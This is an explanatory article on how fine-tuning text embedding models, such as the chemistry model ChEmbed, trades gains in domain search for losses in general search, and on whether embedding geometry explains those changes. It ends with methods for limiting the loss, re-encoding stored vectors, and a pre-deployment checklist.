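| General clustering | 0.458 | 0.434 |
| General classification | 0.684 | 0.698 |

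For the two kinds of chemistry search, a query scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/10, and 0 if it isn't in the top ten. General search uses a similar score that allows for several relevant results.

The gain in preprint search is solid, since the test used 5,000 queries over 69,457 paragraphs. Language models wrote the training queries and a different one wrote the test queries, so the gain might be smaller on real chemists' questions. The test also counts only one passage per query as correct, but a chemist who reviewed 50 searches found at least one other strongly relevant passage in the results of 32.

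The loss in general search is also convincing, because the ten tasks average almost 1,500 queries each. The two encyclopedic tests, with 27 and 18 queries, are too small to decide anything. If the right passage for a single query slips from first to second place, the score drops by about 0.02 on the larger test and 0.03 on the smaller one. The p-value on the smaller test was 0.125, the value we would get if only four queries had changed and all four had got worse, since 2 of the 16 possible combinations of gains and losses are that extreme.

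Averages can hide these changes. The mean over the three chemistry search tasks barely moved, from 0.746 to 0.741, because the gain on preprints nearly cancelled the apparent losses on encyclopedia pages.

### Why the geometry may not explain the scores

Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues say it is plausible that preprint search improved because the preprints spread out, but that their data can't prove it. Several of their results are reasons to be cautious about this explanation.

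Encyclopedic passages also spread out a lot, but search among them didn't improve. The geometric measurements cover only passages, while search depends on how close each query is to the right passage compared with the wrong ones, so passages could spread out without any query moving closer to its answer.

The two tokenizer versions are another reason for doubt, because their mean cosines changed in a similar way but their gains on one test were very different. They score almost the same on preprint search (0.879 and 0.882). On a test that asked for compounds with a given chemical role, such as blocking a particular enzyme, the general model scored 0.176, the version with the original tokenizer 0.203, and the version with the extended one 0.315. Much of the performance on this test depended on matching words. When the researchers deleted the name of the role from the descriptions, the best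 score fell to 0.091 and the general model's to 0.052.

Studies of other models also find a loose link between mean cosine and search quality. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* compares eight encoders of Latin. Two of them had the same mean cosine, 0.60, but were at opposite ends of the ranking for search quality. Across all eight, the rank correlation between mean cosine and search quality was −0.62, which could be chance with so few models. The margin between related and unrelated pairs had a much stronger correlation with search quality, at 0.90. This is expected, because a search succeeds exactly when the related text is closer to the query than the unrelated ones.

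*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) tests whether the effect of crowding on search depends on its cause. Making texts longer by repeating them crowded the vectors mildly and did little harm to search, while joining texts on different subjects crowded them strongly and did a lot of harm. The paper concludes that crowding hurts search mainly when it comes from mixed meanings. But the harmful case also had more crowding, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the cause from the effect of the amount.

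Spreading vectors out might help one task and hurt another. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), search benefits from evenly spread vectors, while clustering and classification benefit from compact groups. This would fit ChEmbed's loss in chemistry clustering, but not its small gain in general classification. A simpler explanation for the loss is that the training data contained no clustering tasks. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), which reviews this research, describes the link between geometry and performance as complex and not yet shown to be causal.

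### Removing a direction and testing again

To find out whether a geometric property matters, researchers can change that property alone and repeat the tests. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, did this with the shared component. They estimated each model's average vector from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, removed that direction from all embeddings, scaled them back to length 1, and ran hundreds of tasks again. As controls, they removed a random direction instead, or applied whitening, which rescales the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions. The last three columns give the change in the average score, in percentage points:

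| Model | Length of average vector | Average direction removed | Random direction removed | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | 0.00 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | −0.02 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base | 0.59 | +0.23 | −0.01 | −1.79 |
| Nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | −0.03 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.64 |

ChEmbed started from Nomic-v1. Removing Nomic-v1's shared direction brought almost no gain, so this alone is unlikely to produce a gain of ten points. The test isn't conclusive for ChEmbed, because the average vector came from Wikipedia and the tasks were general. Chemistry preprints have a longer average vector of their own, which may include features they share as chemistry texts.

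The missing experiment is to add the general model's shared direction back to ChEmbed's passage vectors, scaled to return their mean cosine to 0.570, and rerun preprint search. This requires first checking that the two models' coordinates match. If the score stayed near 0.879, the spreading itself wouldn't explain the gain. Adding a random direction of the same length would be a control.

The whitening column also shows that more isotropy isn't always better. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *REZE*, saw much larger losses when they whitened embeddings after fine-tuning. With 100 training examples, an E5 model's average score on chemistry tasks fell from 0.767 to 0.438. They estimated the directions from these few examples, which probably explains part of the loss. Their own training method also raised isotropy, by a factor of more than two on the chemistry texts, but its score was higher,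 at 0.801.

### Mixing the two models

Another experiment moves gradually from one model to the other. If θ_G stands for all the weights of the general model and θ_F for those of the fine-tuned one, then

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_G + α θ_F

gives a mixture for every α between 0 and 1, without any training. One can measure the geometry and all the scores at each step. Suppose ChEmbed's general search had fully recovered at some mixture whose mean cosine was still close to 0.03. The spreading then couldn't be what had lowered it. A mixture changes many properties at once, though, so the method is better at ruling out explanations than at proving one.

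Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026), in *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, combined this with a more direct intervention. They worked with a model that embeds videos and text in the same space. It found videos well from a description of the scene but confused opposite actions, such as pushing and pulling a cup. Fine-tuning on such actions improved this and damaged general search. To prevent the damage, they added a term to the loss that penalises each embedding for moving away from its old position:

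keep loss = 1 − cos(F(x), G(x))

The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right video ranked first. For the last column, the collection also contained a reversed copy of every clip.

| Version | General search | Search with reversed copies |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.4 | 55.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.7 | 57.8 |
| With a penalty on changes in the weights | 56.6 | 56.4 |
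| Mixed half and half with the general model | 58.9 | 61.0 |
| With the keep loss | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| With the keep loss and a loss that separates reversed clips | 58.4 | 63.2 |

The average cosine between a clip's old and new embeddings was 0.811 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.984 in the version in the last row. A model whose outputs hardly move should keep its old abilities, but this one also learned a surprising amount, because the useful change was a small one between each clip and its reversed copy.

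The distance the weights moved was a poor guide to how well the model kept its general search ability. With the keep loss, the weights moved about as far as in ordinary fine-tuning, but in a different direction. The penalty on the weights held them much closer to their starting values but protected general search less than the keep loss did.

Oyama and colleagues also compared 28 variants, including mixtures and different learning rates. General search performance correlated at 0.92 with how close the embeddings had stayed to their old positions, and at 0.81 with the share of ten neighbours they had kept. These figures, together with the correlation of 0.93 between the two measures, give partial correlations of about 0.8 for closeness with neighbours held constant, and about −0.3 for neighbours with closeness held constant. Displacement therefore predicted the loss in general search performance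 better than neighbour overlap did. Because the two measures are so strongly related, Oyama and colleagues call this a tendency and don't claim to have separated their effects.

This is the best evidence so far that moving the embeddings causes the loss of general ability, because the researchers controlled the movement. It comes from two video models, a main one and a second that behaved similarly. The researchers also used the test data to choose the strength of the keep loss, although general search stayed within 0.7 points of the original at every moderate or high strength they tried.

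### How common the loss is

Other fine-tuned models show results similar to ChEmbed's. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) examines a Qwen3 embedding model that others had tuned to find skills, which are written procedures for AI agents. Tuning had raised its score on that task from 52.2 to 66.2 but lowered its average over 15 general tasks from 49.9 to 45.4. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), five of eight models tuned on one patent collection got worse on another. The two models that had scored best on the second collection before this tuning got worse on it under both training recipes.

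The damage can easily go unnoticed. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a search system at a Romanian government agency. Training on support tickets raised the share of ticket searches with the right result in the first ten from 66.3% to 85.0%. Nothing in the training curves or casual use suggested a problem. Only a separate test on the agency's documents showed that the share for document searches had fallen from 88.1% to 84.9%. That is a difference of just four of 126 queries, but all the other measures of document search fell as well.

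Fine-tuning sometimes reduces general performance only slightly. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) trained models to follow search instructions despite distracting texts, and their general benchmark scores hardly changed. *Axis-LoRA* (2026) adapted three models to search personal memories, using small trainable additions to the frozen weights, with the additions set to a quarter of their full strength. On six general search tasks, the models lost 0.02, 0.50 and 1.10 points, with the smallest model losing the most.

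It can also help to check which query words affect a model's search scores less after fine-tuning. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) deletes one word of a query at a time and records how the scores change. For a query seeking evidence disproving a claim about Shakespeare, fine-tuning made the model much more sensitive to "disproving" and less sensitive to the words of the claim. This is only one query, but the method takes little enough computation to repeat on hundreds.

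### Ways to limit it

Gentler training can avoid lowering precision outside the training domain. In *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (2025), six rounds of training on everyday questions raised precision on them by 22% but lowered it on medical questions by 8%. With milder settings, precision on medical questions rose by 4%.

To supply the missing kind of text, Mușetoiu had a local language model write questions about the agency's documents and added 1,962 question–document pairs to the training data. Document search returned to 88.1%, and ticket search stayed at 85.0%. The document search figure is probably too high, because the same language model wrote the test questions.

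Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, compared four penalties that limit how much a model for finding skills changes during training. One kept the embeddings near their old positions, one preserved the old similarity scores, and two kept the weights near their starting values, one of them with extra protection for important weights. Aggressive training had lowered the share of right skills found on unfamiliar tasks from 0.85 to 0.65, and all four penalties brought it back to 0.85. They also raised the score on the synthetic queries the model was trained for from 0.58 to about 0.61. The unfamiliar set has only ten tasks, so it can't show which penalty is best.

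Lee and colleagues penalise movement more selectively. They find directions along which the average vectors of the training data sets differ, shrink those differences in the general model's embeddings, and penalise the tuned model for moving away from the result. This helped most where training on mixed data had badly hurt performance. On code search with 100 examples, a Qwen3 model scored 0.40 when trained on the target task alone, 0.12 after an extra round on mixed data, and 0.41 when that round included the penalty. On chemistry tasks, the benefit was small and inconsistent.

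One option is to merge the weights of separately trained models. Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval*, did this with models trained on medical and general data. In four families of models, the best combination beat a single model trained on all the data by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Sasaki, Ohshima and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Model Merging in Domain-Specific Ad-hoc Retrieval*, merged a search model with a language model for the domain, without further training. They recommend this mainly when training data are scarce.

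Mixing the two models' weights can fail if the models have moved too far apart. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that no mixing ratio gave a recommendation model both good recommendations and its old language ability. By contrast, in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a bird-recognition model with weights halfway between the two sets regained some of its accuracy on unfamiliar species and lost none on familiar ones, though this was a single run.

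### What happens to stored vectors

A search system normally encodes its documents once and stores the vectors. After an update, the fine-tuned model encodes new queries, and comparing them with stored vectors from the general model can give meaningless results. In the toy model with "great" at (4, 3) and "terrible" at (3, 4), suppose the new model is the old one rotated by 90 degrees. The query "great" moves to (−3, 4). Its cosine is 0 with the stored vector for "great" and 0.28 with the one for "terrible", so the search returns the opposite word first. Re-encoding both stored words with the new model fixes this.

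ChEmbed encodes about 165 texts per second on one mid-range graphics processor, so ten million passages would take 17 hours and a billion would take 70 days. Wei and colleagues' shopping search system has billions of products, and re-encoding them after every update required too much computation, so they trained only the part that encodes queries. Training only that part can work, but the version that also pushed queries away from poorly rated products showed that it's risky.

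Fixed cut-offs also need rechecking. A program might treat two preprints as related when their cosine is above 0.6. That is barely above the general model's average of 0.570, but it would be very strict in ChEmbed, where the average is 0.030.

### Checks before deployment

1. List every task and kind of text the model will serve, including those nobody tuned it for, and decide how large a loss is acceptable for each.
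2. Run the general model through the new encoding program and confirm that its vectors stay the same.
3. Test both models on new queries for each item on the list, preferably from real users, and compare them query by query. If the differences between the models have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 18 queries give a standard error of 0.07, and 900 give 0.01.
4. Fine-tune again with another seed and repeat the tests, to see which gains and losses persist.
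5. Sort the items by how many neighbours they lost, read the top of the list, and turn anything suspicious into a new test.
6. If a loss is too large, try mixing the weights first, because it needs no training. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), a report on a fashion search model, tries ten values of α but picks the best on the same benchmarks it reports. It's safer to choose α on separate queries. If mixing doesn't help, retrain with added data or a keep loss, or go on using the general model for the task that suffers.
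7. Re-encode all stored texts into a new index, set new cut-offs, and switch queries and documents to the new model at the same moment.
8. Send a small share of live searches to the new index first, and keep the old model and its index until the results hold up.
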